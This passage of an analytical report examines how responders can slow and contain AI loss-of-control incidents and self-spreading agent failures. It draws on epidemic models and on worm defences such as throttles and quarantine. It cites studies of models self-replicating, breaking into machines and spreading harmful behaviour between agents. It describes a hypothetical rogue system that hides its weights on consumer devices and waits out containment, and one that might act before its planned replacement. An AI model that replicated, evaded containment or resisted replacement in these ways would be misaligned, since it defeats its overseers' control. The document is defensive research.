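The end of a run also stops only the agent's own actions, so files it deleted stay deleted. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models treated the real systems they compromised as part of an exercise. Ending the test did not repair those systems. One run can also start another. In a chain experiment by Air and colleagues, each copy received the original prompt and went on to attack the next machine, so no single session had to last long.

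Defenders can shorten T themselves, which armies can seldom do. A company that issues credentials valid for an hour instead of a month raises the speed an intruding agent needs without slowing the agent down. But every legitimate agent must then renew its credentials every hour, and the renewal service becomes one more thing that can break.

### Failures with no aim

The invoice agent that pays twice has no target sum or deadline. A duplicate payment on the tenth day costs as much as one on the first, and the harm continues until engineers repair the agent.

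This reverses the situation at St. Vith, where the Germans had to hurry and each day they lost helped the Americans. Here the company has to hurry, and delay does not weaken the fault. A payment ceiling held for a week only reduces how much the company loses each hour, without bringing the fault any closer to ending.

The arithmetic still looks similar. If the company can bear a total loss L and the repair takes F hours, it must keep its losses below L/F an hour. A company that is losing $60,000 an hour and can survive losing $600,000 has ten hours to make the repair. A ceiling that cuts the loss to $20,000 an hour gives it thirty. That is enough for a 24-hour repair, during which the company would lose $480,000, but not for a 40-hour repair, during which it would lose $800,000 even if the ceiling worked as designed.

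Unlike the attacker's T, F depends on the responders' work, and halving it reduces the total loss as much as halving the rate of loss does. A slowing measure can therefore do harm if it delays the repair. If the fault appears only on large invoices, a low ceiling may hide it from the engineers trying to reproduce it. A measure that cuts the loss rate by a third but doubles the repair time increases the total loss by a third. People may also work less urgently to end the loss if its rate is tolerable.

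Some failures have no goal but still face a deadline set by outside events. A faulty share-trading agent, for example, has to stop when the exchange closes for the night, which helps the responders. Other deadlines hurt them. If a company overwrites its backups after thirty days, it has only that long to notice that a fault has corrupted its records and restore them.

Within one organisation, the circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher prescribes for accidental loss of control include automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks and limits on how fast systems may make decisions on their own. These limits slow the systems without stopping them. If the breaker fails, the systems should disconnect by default. After a halt, they should restart in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has confirmed that the danger is over. Quick resets make sense because the trouble comes from how the systems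 interact and stops once they are disconnected.

His category of accidents also includes "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI across important sectors over many years and lose the skills to manage without it. The process has no aim, but each year of delay makes the repair harder because the people who would carry it out are forgetting how. Slowing it gains time only if somebody uses that time to maintain the skills.

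### Systems that can wait

The worst case for a delaying defence is an AI system that works against its operators and has no deadline. Slowing it postpones the harm without making the system fail. The first condition does not hold, so the defenders need some other way for the delay to end in their favour.

Gruetzemacher plans a response only for scenarios where regaining control would be extremely costly. No response plan can help where regaining control would be impossible, so infrastructure has to be hardened beforehand to make it possible, even if still costly. Delay matters most near the boundary between the two cases, as in the self-exfiltration window, and it is valuable only if someone removes the system in the time gained.

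His escalation ladder for hostile systems has three classes of severity:

| Class | What responders do to a hostile system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Watch it more closely, isolate particular systems, deploy other AI against it; disrupt one data centre at most |
| 1 | Close computing clusters or cloud regions, cut networks, disable autonomous robots |
| 2 | Shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

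Each step stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Resetting quickly, as a circuit breaker is meant to do, would be a serious mistake because lifting containment too early brings the danger back.

Gruetzemacher gives an example of how a system might exploit the mistake. Before responders contain it, the system splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the program finds signs that the authorities are relaxing their measures, it reassembles the system, which now has the experience of one failed attempt. He concedes that this might take too much computation and that the result might be very slow. The example is speculative, but the difficulty doesn't depend on its details, because a dormant system loses almost nothing by waiting while a country is harmed every day its networks stay cut.

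Containment on this scale thus gives the responders their own deadline, because they can tolerate the closure for only so long. Gruetzemacher recognises that containment does more damage the longer the search for the system takes. Leaving the restrictions in place permanently or replacing the affected equipment entirely would be a sure answer, but he thinks neither is likely unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. He also expects a rogue system would probably stay quiet while contained, which would make it very tempting to switch everything back on.

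Two parts of the framework fit patient systems poorly. Gruetzemacher suggests that responders move up a class when the damage to society is about equal to the damage the harsher measures would cause. A system that quietly gathers resources might do little damage until the end, and would never reach that threshold. Elsewhere he weighs the harm from the harshest measures against the threat instead of the damage already done. This works better, but it requires someone to judge a threat they can barely see.

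The framework also offers little guidance on how to tell a hostile system from an accident, a gap he acknowledges. Responders who escalate against an accident lose days of service unnecessarily, while those who use a quick-reset breaker against a patient adversary let it back in.

### Earlier plans from RAND and Apollo Research

Two plans from 2025 place the decisive moment earlier. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) put it at detection in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They argue that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Responders may then think the failure has just begun when it started weeks earlier.

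They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared detection criteria, government tracking of computing resources, and regular escalation exercises. They think containment measures should be rapid and flexible, which is hard to reconcile with the approvals that Gruetzemacher's ladder requires unless officials settle most of them beforehand. Some governments have begun planning. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

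*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concentrates on what happens before an incident. It sorts loss of control into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Gruetzemacher's "extremely costly" corresponds roughly to the bounded degree.

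They place a scenario on this scale by its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting it requires both keeping the AI system from doing anything further and halting the process it has already begun. They compare halting the process to catching a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. The distinction is useful to anyone planning a delay, because switching off an agent does not halt the errors it has already passed on.

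Their measurements are less helpful. They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios of lost control concrete enough to put a cost on. They reason that longer interruptions should generally mean larger economic losses, citing evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. They use the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence because the scenarios contain too little information about duration to estimate persistence separately. Their chart therefore cannot distinguish a disaster that takes an hour from one of equal cost that takes a year, though a response that works by slowing would have a far better chance against the year-long one.

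Stix and colleagues do not expect relief to arrive. They foresee a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something sets it off. Giving AI the right goals would not end this state, because ordinary malfunctions could still trigger a disaster. Society would have to hold the danger in check indefinitely by restricting what AI systems can reach and do, monitoring them closely, and keeping emergency plans that are easy to carry out. This is an area defence with no end date, and it would have to be sustainable in a way that the defence of St. Vith was not, since the troops there were nearly out of food and ammunition within a week.

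### Can models copy themselves and persist?

All this matters much less if AI systems cannot survive outside their operators' control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself, including the weights and the software that runs them, on other machines without human supervision. To persist, the agent must also keep those copies running while people try to remove them.

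In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them elsewhere and staying there for long periods. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving fast. Another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, reported that a model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, finds that these two studies suggest opposite conclusions and that neither demonstrated sustained replication against realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources while evading detection.

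Newer experiments have closed part of that gap. Air and colleagues, mostly at Palisade Research, also required the agent to break into the target. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Both were installing an openly available model because they had no access to their own weights. One small, openly available model copied itself in a third of its attempts. From a single prompt, it then spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help.

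The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and login details where the agent could find them. The researchers also supplied the target's address, and every target had a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. They ended the chain after three new copies, so it provides evidence about copying but little about whether copies would survive an attempt to remove them.

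The most recent results concern much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at Anthropic with the kind of computing power found in television boxes and smart ovens. Models small enough for such devices can already do many of the steps of self-replication but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process in simplified tests. At their past rate of improvement, the small models would catch up with it by the end of 2026.

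Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. A Taiwanese news report, 林's *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製* (2026), adds that GLM-5.2 directed the work from an outside server and installed a smaller model on the devices. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2 got the smaller model running on all eight devices. In that setup, responders could halt the spread by cutting off one server. They would lose that option once a single small model could both direct the work and run on the devices.

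Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, but on powerful servers, which are comparatively few and usually have an owner who pays the bill. The slower kind would run on cheap devices that hardly anyone checks, and nobody could switch it off from a central point. It would be easier to outpace than the faster kind but harder to remove. Anthropic's advice, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), is to make spreading difficult but also to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

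Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, so their results don't show whether a model would try any of this unprompted. They report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. Whether models would do this unprompted doesn't matter if a person deliberately releases a self-copying agent.

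### Whom does time favour?

The argument that time favours the system rests mostly on the number of copies, since responders must find each one. A failed attempt does little to set the system back, because many copies can keep trying a difficult target until one gets in, as *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found in an isolated test network. Detection is also slow compared with copying. Air and colleagues put the time per copy at an hour or less, against a median of ten days before a company notices an intrusion.

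But a system that is spreading has to do things people can notice. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new programs serving a model, and network scanning. They caution that ordinary AI work produces some of the same signs and that their agents never settled on one way of moving files. Even so, the system has to choose between growing and hiding. If it hides, it only survives, while manufacturers patch devices, owners throw old ones away, and governments agree on who may order what. A hidden copy also doesn't become more capable unless it risks detection to fetch a newer model.

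Time probably favours the system while nobody knows about it. After that, time can favour the defenders, but only if they use it. A government that learns of a slow replicator and then spends six months debating which ministry is responsible gives the system the kind of time Clausewitz had in mind.

Defenders may also be able to impose a deadline on a system that has none. Gruetzemacher proposes hardware that stops autonomous robots from working unless a facility under human control regularly renews their cryptographic permission. A hostile system that controlled such robots would lose them when their permission expired, so slowing it until then would be enough to take them away. This hardware lock has to be in place before the emergency, however, and it would do nothing about the millions of cheap devices people already own.

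A deadline can also provoke the attack it is meant to defeat. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system with goals of its own might take significant risks if it knew its operators would soon replace it. An early, ill-prepared attempt should be easier to detect and contain than one the system has spent years preparing. Operators who announce a replacement date should therefore be ready for trouble before that date, when the system has the most reason to act.

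## How much a slower spread is worth

Tripling the time a failure takes to double can cut the number of affected systems by 99% or barely change it. The effect depends mostly on when a fix arrives and whether affected systems recover without one.

### Ten faulty deployments

Suppose AI agents at many companies exchange messages, and ten of them have picked up a faulty instruction. Each affected agent passes it to one more every hour, so the total goes from 10 to 20 to 40. This growth is exponential, meaning that the number of new cases is proportional to the number of existing ones, and its doubling time is one hour.

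Responders notice the fault at hour 2, when it has reached 40 deployments, and engineers expect to have a fix at hour 12. If nobody acts, the number of affected deployments doubles ten more times before the fix arrives. If the responders stop the spread at once, the number stays at 40. If they instead slow the doubling time to three hours, perhaps by limiting how many messages each agent can send, the number doubles three and a third times and reaches 40 × 2^(10/3), or about 403.

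| Response at hour 2 | Affected if the fix comes at hour 12 | Affected if it comes at hour 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,960 | About 168 million, if that many exist |
| Slow to a three-hour doubling time | About 403 | About 6,450 |
| Stop | 40 | 40 |

With a fix at hour 12, slowing results in 363 more cases than stopping. That may be acceptable if stopping means cutting off thousands of companies whose agents work correctly. But fixes are often late, and a twelve-hour delay multiplies the total under slowing by 16. The harm from stopping, mainly lost service, grows roughly in proportion to the wait, while the harm from slowing grows exponentially, so slowing suits a short wait much better than a long one.

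When the fix time is uncertain, planning around its average underestimates the expected harm from a slowed failure. If the fix is equally likely to come at hour 12 or hour 24, a planner who uses the average, hour 18, would expect about 1,600 affected deployments. The expected number is actually about 3,400, the average of 403 at hour 12 and 6,450 at hour 24, because a fix six hours later than average adds far more affected deployments than a fix six hours earlier prevents.

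### The doubling time responders need

Responders who know how many cases they can tolerate can work backwards. Let t be the time of detection, N the number affected then, T the time of the fix and L the tolerable number. With a doubling time of d, the fault will have reached N × 2^((T − t)/d) deployments when the fix arrives. Setting this equal to L and solving for d gives the shortest doubling time that is good enough:

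d = (T − t) / log2(L/N)

The denominator, log2(L/N), is the number of doublings it takes for N to reach L. If 40 deployments are affected now and the companies can tolerate 1,000, the number can double 4.64 times before it reaches that limit. If the fix arrives at hour 12, ten hours from now, the doubling time must be at least about 2.2 hours. If it arrives at hour 24, the doubling time must be at least about 4.7 hours, so the measure that slows doubling to three hours would be too weak.

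Late detection lets the fault double more times before anyone responds, and it leaves less time to respond. If the responders notice the fault at hour 5, with 320 deployments affected, they need a doubling time of 4.3 hours to stay under 1,000 until hour 12. If they notice it at hour 6, they need a doubling time of 9.3 hours. By hour 7 the fault has already reached 1,280 deployments, so slowing it can no longer keep the total under 1,000.

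The formula's result also depends heavily on how fast the original failure spreads. If the slow replicator that Zhou and Freeman expect took three days to double, forty copies would take two weeks to become 1,000, compared with less than five hours for the faulty agents.

Assuming pure doubling somewhat overstates the benefit of slowing the spread, because it ignores the limited number of deployments. With 100,000 deployments, the fault would reach about 29,000 by hour 12 rather than 40,960 if nobody acted, because many messages would go to agents that already had it. The figure for the slowed spread would hardly change.

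### Three patterns of harm

Counting cases is enough to measure the loss if each case does the same damage once. At $100 per affected deployment, slowing the spread until hour 12 reduces the loss from $4.1 million to about $40,000.

If each affected deployment keeps losing money every hour, slowing the spread reduces harm by less than it reduces the number of cases. Between hours 2 and 12, an unchecked spread produces about 59,000 deployment-hours of harm and a slowed one about 1,570, a 38-fold reduction, compared with a hundredfold reduction in cases. This is because most cases in a fast outbreak are recent and have had less time to do damage than those in a slow one.

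Harm can also jump at a threshold. Suppose a payment network that all the companies share will fail once 1,000 agents misbehave. If the fix arrives at hour 12, a three-hour doubling time is almost as good as stopping the spread, because the network survives either way. A two-hour doubling time leads to 1,280 cases, and the network fails before the fix arrives. If the fix slips to hour 24, even a three-hour doubling time only delays the failure from just before hour 7 to about hour 16. The companies could spend those nine hours preparing for the network to go down.

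Or most of the damage may come at the start. If the fault makes agents publish a password that all the companies share, the first deployment does nearly all the harm, and it hardly matters whether 40 or 403 others follow. Slowing or stopping the spread at hour 2 won't make the password secret again, so the responders would do better to change it.

### If no fix arrives

Without a fix, the outcome depends on whether affected deployments recover. If they never do, a slowed fault still reaches almost every deployment, only later. With 100,000 deployments, the fault reaches 99% at about hour 20 if unchecked and at about hour 56 if slowed.

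When cases can recover, whether the fault keeps spreading depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases each case causes. In the simplest models, each case passes the fault on at a rate β and recovers at a rate γ, so it lasts 1/γ on average and R = β/γ. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026) derives this ratio for a general population whose members switch between two states. The fault dies out if R is below 1. Setting γ to zero gives the earlier model, in which no case recovers.

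R contains no unit of time, so it doesn't measure how fast a failure spreads. The doubling time is ln 2/(β − γ), where ln 2 is about 0.69. If administrators clean each affected deployment after five hours on average, a one-hour doubling time implies an R of about 4.5. Cutting the transmission rate β by 52% triples the doubling time and lowers R to about 2.2. But a measure that slowed all traffic, including the messages administrators use for cleaning, could triple the doubling time and leave R at 4.5, which would delay the outbreak without making it smaller.

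Suppose that a cleaned deployment is immune, because cleaning it also removes the weakness. The share z that the fault ever reaches then satisfies the final-size equation:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If the fault reaches a share z of deployments over the whole outbreak, each deployment faces an average of Rz attempts to pass it the fault. If contacts are random, its chance of escaping all of them is e^(−Rz). That chance equals the share never affected, 1 − z, so z is about 80% for R = 2 and 31% for R = 1.2. In this model, slowing the spread reduces how many deployments are affected as well as delaying it, even if the fix never comes, provided that the slowing lowers R.

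If cleaned deployments can catch the fault again, the outbreak doesn't die out. *Stochastic predator-prey compartment model with cyclic and non-cyclic transition pathways and mortality* (2026) includes this case and finds that above R = 1 the unaffected share settles at 1/R. The rest are affected, though which deployments those are changes over time.

| R | Share ever affected, if recovery gives immunity | Share affected at any one time, if it does not |
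|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 99% | 78% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
| Below 1 | Close to none | None in the long run |

If responders get R below 1, they no longer need a fix by a certain hour. Each existing case then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in all, counting itself. The 40 deployments affected at hour 2 would lead to about 400 cases at R = 0.9, or 80 at R = 0.5, however long the fix took. In the example with five-hour cleaning, getting R below 1 would require cutting transmission by more than three quarters.

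### The culminating point

In the seventh book of *On War*, Clausewitz argues that an attack loses strength as it advances. The attacking army has to garrison the places it takes, guard a longer supply line and do without the men it has lost. Unless the enemy makes peace first, the army reaches a culminating point, where it has just enough strength left to defend itself. If it goes further, it invites a counterattack stronger than its own advance.

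Delay works against armies in large part because an attacker who loses a week also uses up a week's fuel and food, so he may be weaker when he gets moving again.

A replicating fault, by contrast, spreads faster as it grows, because each deployment it reaches becomes another source. In the unchecked example, the fault gains 40 deployments in the hour after detection and 20,480 in the hour before the fix was due. Ten hours of slow advance would usually tire an army, but slowing the fault doesn't weaken it. If the responders held it to a three-hour doubling time until hour 12 and then lifted the limits without a fix, it would go back to doubling hourly and reach 40,960 deployments less than seven hours later.

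Still, a replicating failure can weaken as it spreads. It runs short of new targets, as in the example with 100,000 deployments, and its message may degrade as it is passed on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed ideas down chains of AI agents that met briefly and lost their conversation history between meetings. Many ideas lost their original content after several hops. One case for American dominance became advice about computer infrastructure. In the example the paper plots, the diluted message still spread just as well, so the dilution was a culminating point only for someone who wanted to spread the original ideology.

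### Contagion between AI agents

The use of epidemic equations for AI agents goes back at least to 2024, when Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. In each round half the agents asked questions and half answered. An infected questioner could pass on a doctored image that made the other agent behave harmfully. If transmission has probability β per chat and recovery has probability γ per round, the infected share c changes at this rate:

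βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The outbreak dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. The factor of 2 appears because only questioners transmit.

Almost all of the million agents had behaved harmfully within 27 to 31 rounds, though Gu and colleagues had planted the image in 1,024 of them at the start to save computation. Their formula implies that, if transmission were certain and no agent recovered, infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. They also tried something close to slowing the spread, cutting each agent's album from ten images to two in a group of 256 so that the doctored image dropped out sooner. In one version of the attack, infecting 90% of the agents then took about 23 rounds instead of 18. Agents recovered faster, but not fast enough to cross the threshold.

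Newer studies use more capable agents and more realistic tasks, and several of them find very little recovery. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an ordinary mistake, an outdated notice about moving a data source, in six widely used systems for running teams of agents. The mistake reached every agent in five of the six systems, including some agents assigned to review the others' work. The best-fitting transmission probabilities ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 per link per round, and the best-fitting recovery probabilities ranged from zero to 0.025.

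With recovery that weak, slower transmission mostly delays the spread. The decentralised networks had the lowest transmission probability, yet the error reached 98% of their agents, compared with 92% in a layered design with a transmission probability of 0.92. Agents in the decentralised networks had more neighbours to catch it from. The spread also depended on where the error started. In one system, an error planted with the supervising agent reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached under 10%.

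More contacts can push R across the threshold even when each agent is no more likely to accept a false claim. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave a false claim to one of six copies of the model grok-4.3. That copy convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours when it had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, a third of the exposed neighbours each time. The experiment was highly controlled, since the researchers told each agent how reliable every source was and the agents followed those figures exactly.

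Niu and colleagues also show that in a small network, the risk of a large outbreak rises gradually as R passes 1. In their simulations of 32 agents, the chance of an outbreak reaching at least seven agents rose from about 5% at R = 0.64 to 20% at R = 1.2. A responder who brings R close to 1 may therefore see a large outbreak or avoid one, whether R is just below 1 or just above it.

For agents that copy each other's bad behaviour, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines R as the number of handoffs an unsafe agent makes before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. Quarantining an unsafe agent lowers R because the agent makes fewer handoffs. The researchers tested adoption by giving agents a half-finished task in which a predecessor was about to do something forbidden. Across four models, agents did harm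 in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of these inherited ones.

If those rates held for every handoff, an unsafe agent would need only 1.1 to 2.5 handoffs before recovery to push R above 1. This is a rough illustration, because Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe histories and tested single handoffs, not chains. It still suggests that a low failure rate in ordinary testing is weak evidence about R.

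### Recovery without immunity

In Wu and colleagues' model, a reset agent can adopt the same behaviour again. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses the same assumption to project an attack among 40,000 agents with five contacts each per cycle. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95–97% of the population ends up infected, depending on the model. If they clean half, the figure falls to 37–58%. At that rate, the projected attack dies out only when each agent has one contact per cycle.

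The paper's equations imply that the attack would die out, even with five contacts, if operators cleaned between two thirds and about four fifths of infected agents every cycle. The paper nevertheless concludes that more frequent cleaning cannot prevent widespread infection by itself. The required rate may well be impractical, but operators could plan for it. If harm is proportional to cases, a standing infection of 37% is also much less harmful than one of 95%.

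Agents might instead become immune without being infected first. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune to self-spreading ideas. They judge the risk from such ideas to be real but limited at present. At R = 2, protecting slightly more than half of the agents would bring the effective R below 1. Written instructions worked less well against the attack in *AgentWorm*. The strongest ones tested reduced its success rate from 65% to 37%, which with five contacts still means nearly two new infections per infected agent per cycle.

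### Growth slower than exponential

The worked example assumes that every affected deployment spreads the fault equally well and keeps finding new targets. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives reason to doubt both assumptions. It describes simulated groups of 30 personal assistants that never talk to each other and can infect one another only through documents their users share. Agents infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and R fell below 1 as clean agents ran out. But the number infected grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps, because an agent had to encounter an infected document to become infected.

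Slowing is worth less when the failure spreads at a steady rate. If the faulty instruction gained 20 deployments an hour from hour 2, it would reach 240 by hour 12, and cutting the rate to a third would leave about 107. Slowing would keep the instruction out of about 133 deployments, compared with more than 40,000 under exponential growth. But delaying the fix also does much less damage. At hour 24 the slowed total would be about 187, rather than the 6,450 reached under exponential growth.

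Agents also varied widely around the average. More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and some chains of infection stalled for more than 20 steps before resuming. Responders who saw such a lull could easily think they had brought R below 1.

The layout of some networks limits how far a failure can spread. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) models agents at a bank whose dependencies run in one direction, with no loops, so a failure affects only the agents downstream of it. In the paper's simulation of 17 agents, one failure led to six being blocked. Slowing the failure would have changed when those six were blocked but not how many agents were blocked, because the dependencies determined that number.

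During an incident, responders would have to work out which of these patterns they faced from a few hours of data. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this can be hard even in a simulation. The researchers fitted epidemic models to alarm spreading through a crowd of AI agents. The model with reinfection followed the overall curve fairly well. The model with immunity could match the long plateau only with a recovery rate of almost zero, which produced an R of 5.0 that they consider uninterpretable. Neither model captured both the rise and what followed with one pair of rates. The doubling time is easier to get because responders can calculate it from case counts, provided they find new cases as fast as they occur.

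## Methods that slow a spreading failure

Engineers tried to slow self-spreading software long before AI agents existed. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. After several worms crossed the internet in the early 2000s, researchers built or simulated defences against them and measured how much time each one gained. There is much less evidence for similar defences against AI failures.

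### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red began probing random internet addresses for a known weakness in Microsoft's web server software. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, with a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute. Administrators blocked its traffic by hand at their own routers and firewalls, which protected parts of the internet but did not halt the worm. Fixing the weakness on most of the machines took sixteen days, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

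Slammer, in January 2003, spread much faster. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Each infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second at first, and the paper's figures imply that the number of infected machines doubled roughly every ten seconds. That number would have grown about 64-fold in the minute an administrator might need to read an alert.

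Cai, Hwang and colleagues (2005) report that the Slammer worm's probing peaked at 55 million probes a second within a few minutes. The roughly 75,000 machines it infected could have sent 300 million a second at their initial rate, so the worm had presumably clogged the network links it needed.

### The virus throttle

*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed slowing worms automatically by limiting how quickly a computer can contact new machines. A healthy computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, and seldom contacts more than one new machine a second, while a fast worm contacts as many different machines as it can. The limit therefore slows the worm and barely affects ordinary use.

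Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, turned the idea into a working program at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories:

1. The program keeps a list of up to five machines that the computer has contacted recently.
2. A connection to a machine on the list goes through at once, as does a connection to a new machine if the list has a free place.
3. Any other connection waits in a queue.
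4. Once a second, the program releases the connection at the head of the queue and adds that machine to the list, dropping the oldest entry if the list is full.
5. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connection attempts.

Because the program delays connections instead of refusing them, a false alarm usually holds the user up for a second or so. The last step, which was new in 2003, makes it possible to stop a worm as well as slow it. The queue fills up only because the program is holding connections back, so slowing the worm also reveals which machine has it.

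The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after the worm had made one connection. It stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before that worm had made any. The throttle took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that attempted only 20 connections a second, and five of those connections got through.

Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines and varied how many had the throttle.

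| Machines with the throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | Full |
| 25% | Little change | Down by about a quarter |
| 50% | Little change | Down by more than half |
| 75% | About half the machines in 20 minutes, and still not all after 70 | About a tenth of the full amount |
| 100% | None | Soon falls to zero |

The throttle keeps a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering one, so eight unprotected machines were enough to infect all sixteen. People also have less incentive to install the throttle because it mostly benefits other people's computers. Hewlett-Packard nevertheless released it as a product in February 2005 (Fisher, 2005, *HPs Virus Throttle Aims to Halt Worms Spread*).

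In larger networks too, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2004) found that rate limits on individual machines slow a worm only in proportion to the share of machines that have them. If throttled machines pass nothing on, throttling half of all machines halves the worm's growth rate, which would have lengthened Slammer's doubling time from ten seconds to twenty. Limits on internet backbone routers worked much better, because each router carries traffic for many machines.

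### Reaction time and coverage

Moore and colleagues asked how quickly and how widely any containment system would have to act. They simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines and counted the infections after 24 hours, which they considered about the least time specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure. The simulation therefore tests whether a defence can limit the spread until a cure is available.

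The paper compared two ways of blocking the worm. With blacklisting, the network drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, so every new infection needs its own entry on the blacklist. With content filtering, the network drops any message containing a recognisable piece of the worm, so one filter blocks every identical copy.

If every machine took part, blacklisting kept infections below 1% as long as the system reacted to each new case within 20 minutes. An infected machine took about that long, on average, to infect another, so reacting faster kept R below 1. Slower reactions only delayed the worm, and if they took two hours or more, it infected everything within the day. Content filtering kept infections below 1% even with a reaction time of up to two hours.

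Faster worms left much less time. For a worm ten times as fast, blacklisting had to work within 3 minutes, and filtering within 18, to limit infection to 10% of machines. For a worm a hundred times as fast, even filtering had to work within about 2 minutes, and Slammer was faster still.

The simulated defences did much worse when some networks did not take part. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering by three quarters of customer networks still let the Code Red-like worm infect more than a quarter of machines. Filtering by just the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because much of the other networks' traffic passes through them. Against the worm ten times as fast, even the 100 largest providers could not reliably keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Those providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the worm spread through the rest.

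Moore and colleagues concluded that a defence would have to work automatically, within minutes, on nearly every path. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a large internet provider is probably a service that many agents share, such as a model host, a cloud platform or a payment processor. A limit set there also covers agents whose owners have not noticed anything wrong.

### Dynamic quarantine and tarpits

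Automatic systems sometimes block healthy machines. If each one must wait for a person to inspect it, the defence may interrupt more work than the worm does. Zou and colleagues proposed dynamic quarantine, which blocks a suspicious machine for a short time and releases it whether or not anyone has inspected it. If the machine still looks suspicious, the system blocks it again.

In a simulation of a worm like Slammer, the system detected an infected machine after an average of five seconds and blocked it for ten, so the machine was blocked two thirds of the time. A healthy machine had about two false alarms a day, which blocked the affected type of connection for a total of 20 seconds.

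The quarantine tripled the worm's doubling time to about 30 seconds. By the paper's equations, the worm then needed a little over six minutes to infect half the machines, instead of two. It still eventually infected all of them, because nobody was cleaning them. The four extra minutes would help an automatic filter, but an administrator could do very little in that time.

Zou and colleagues then added cleaning, at an average of 100 seconds per infected machine. Their figures imply that the quarantine cut R from about 7 to 2.5, still too high to end the outbreak. R would have fallen below 1 only if cleaning took less than about 37 seconds on average. No human team cleans machines that fast, and even 100 seconds is optimistic.

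A tarpit is a decoy that delays a worm. The best-known one, LaBrea, answered probes sent to unused internet addresses and kept those connections open, so that part of the worm was held up. Moore and colleagues were unsure how well this worked, even in ideal conditions. It applied to only one type of connection, which Slammer did not use, and both research teams expected future worms to avoid it easily.

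### Limits and permissions for AI agents

People who run AI agents can slow a failure in several ways, and some of them closely resemble the worm defences.

| Measure | What it slows | What it leaves running | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
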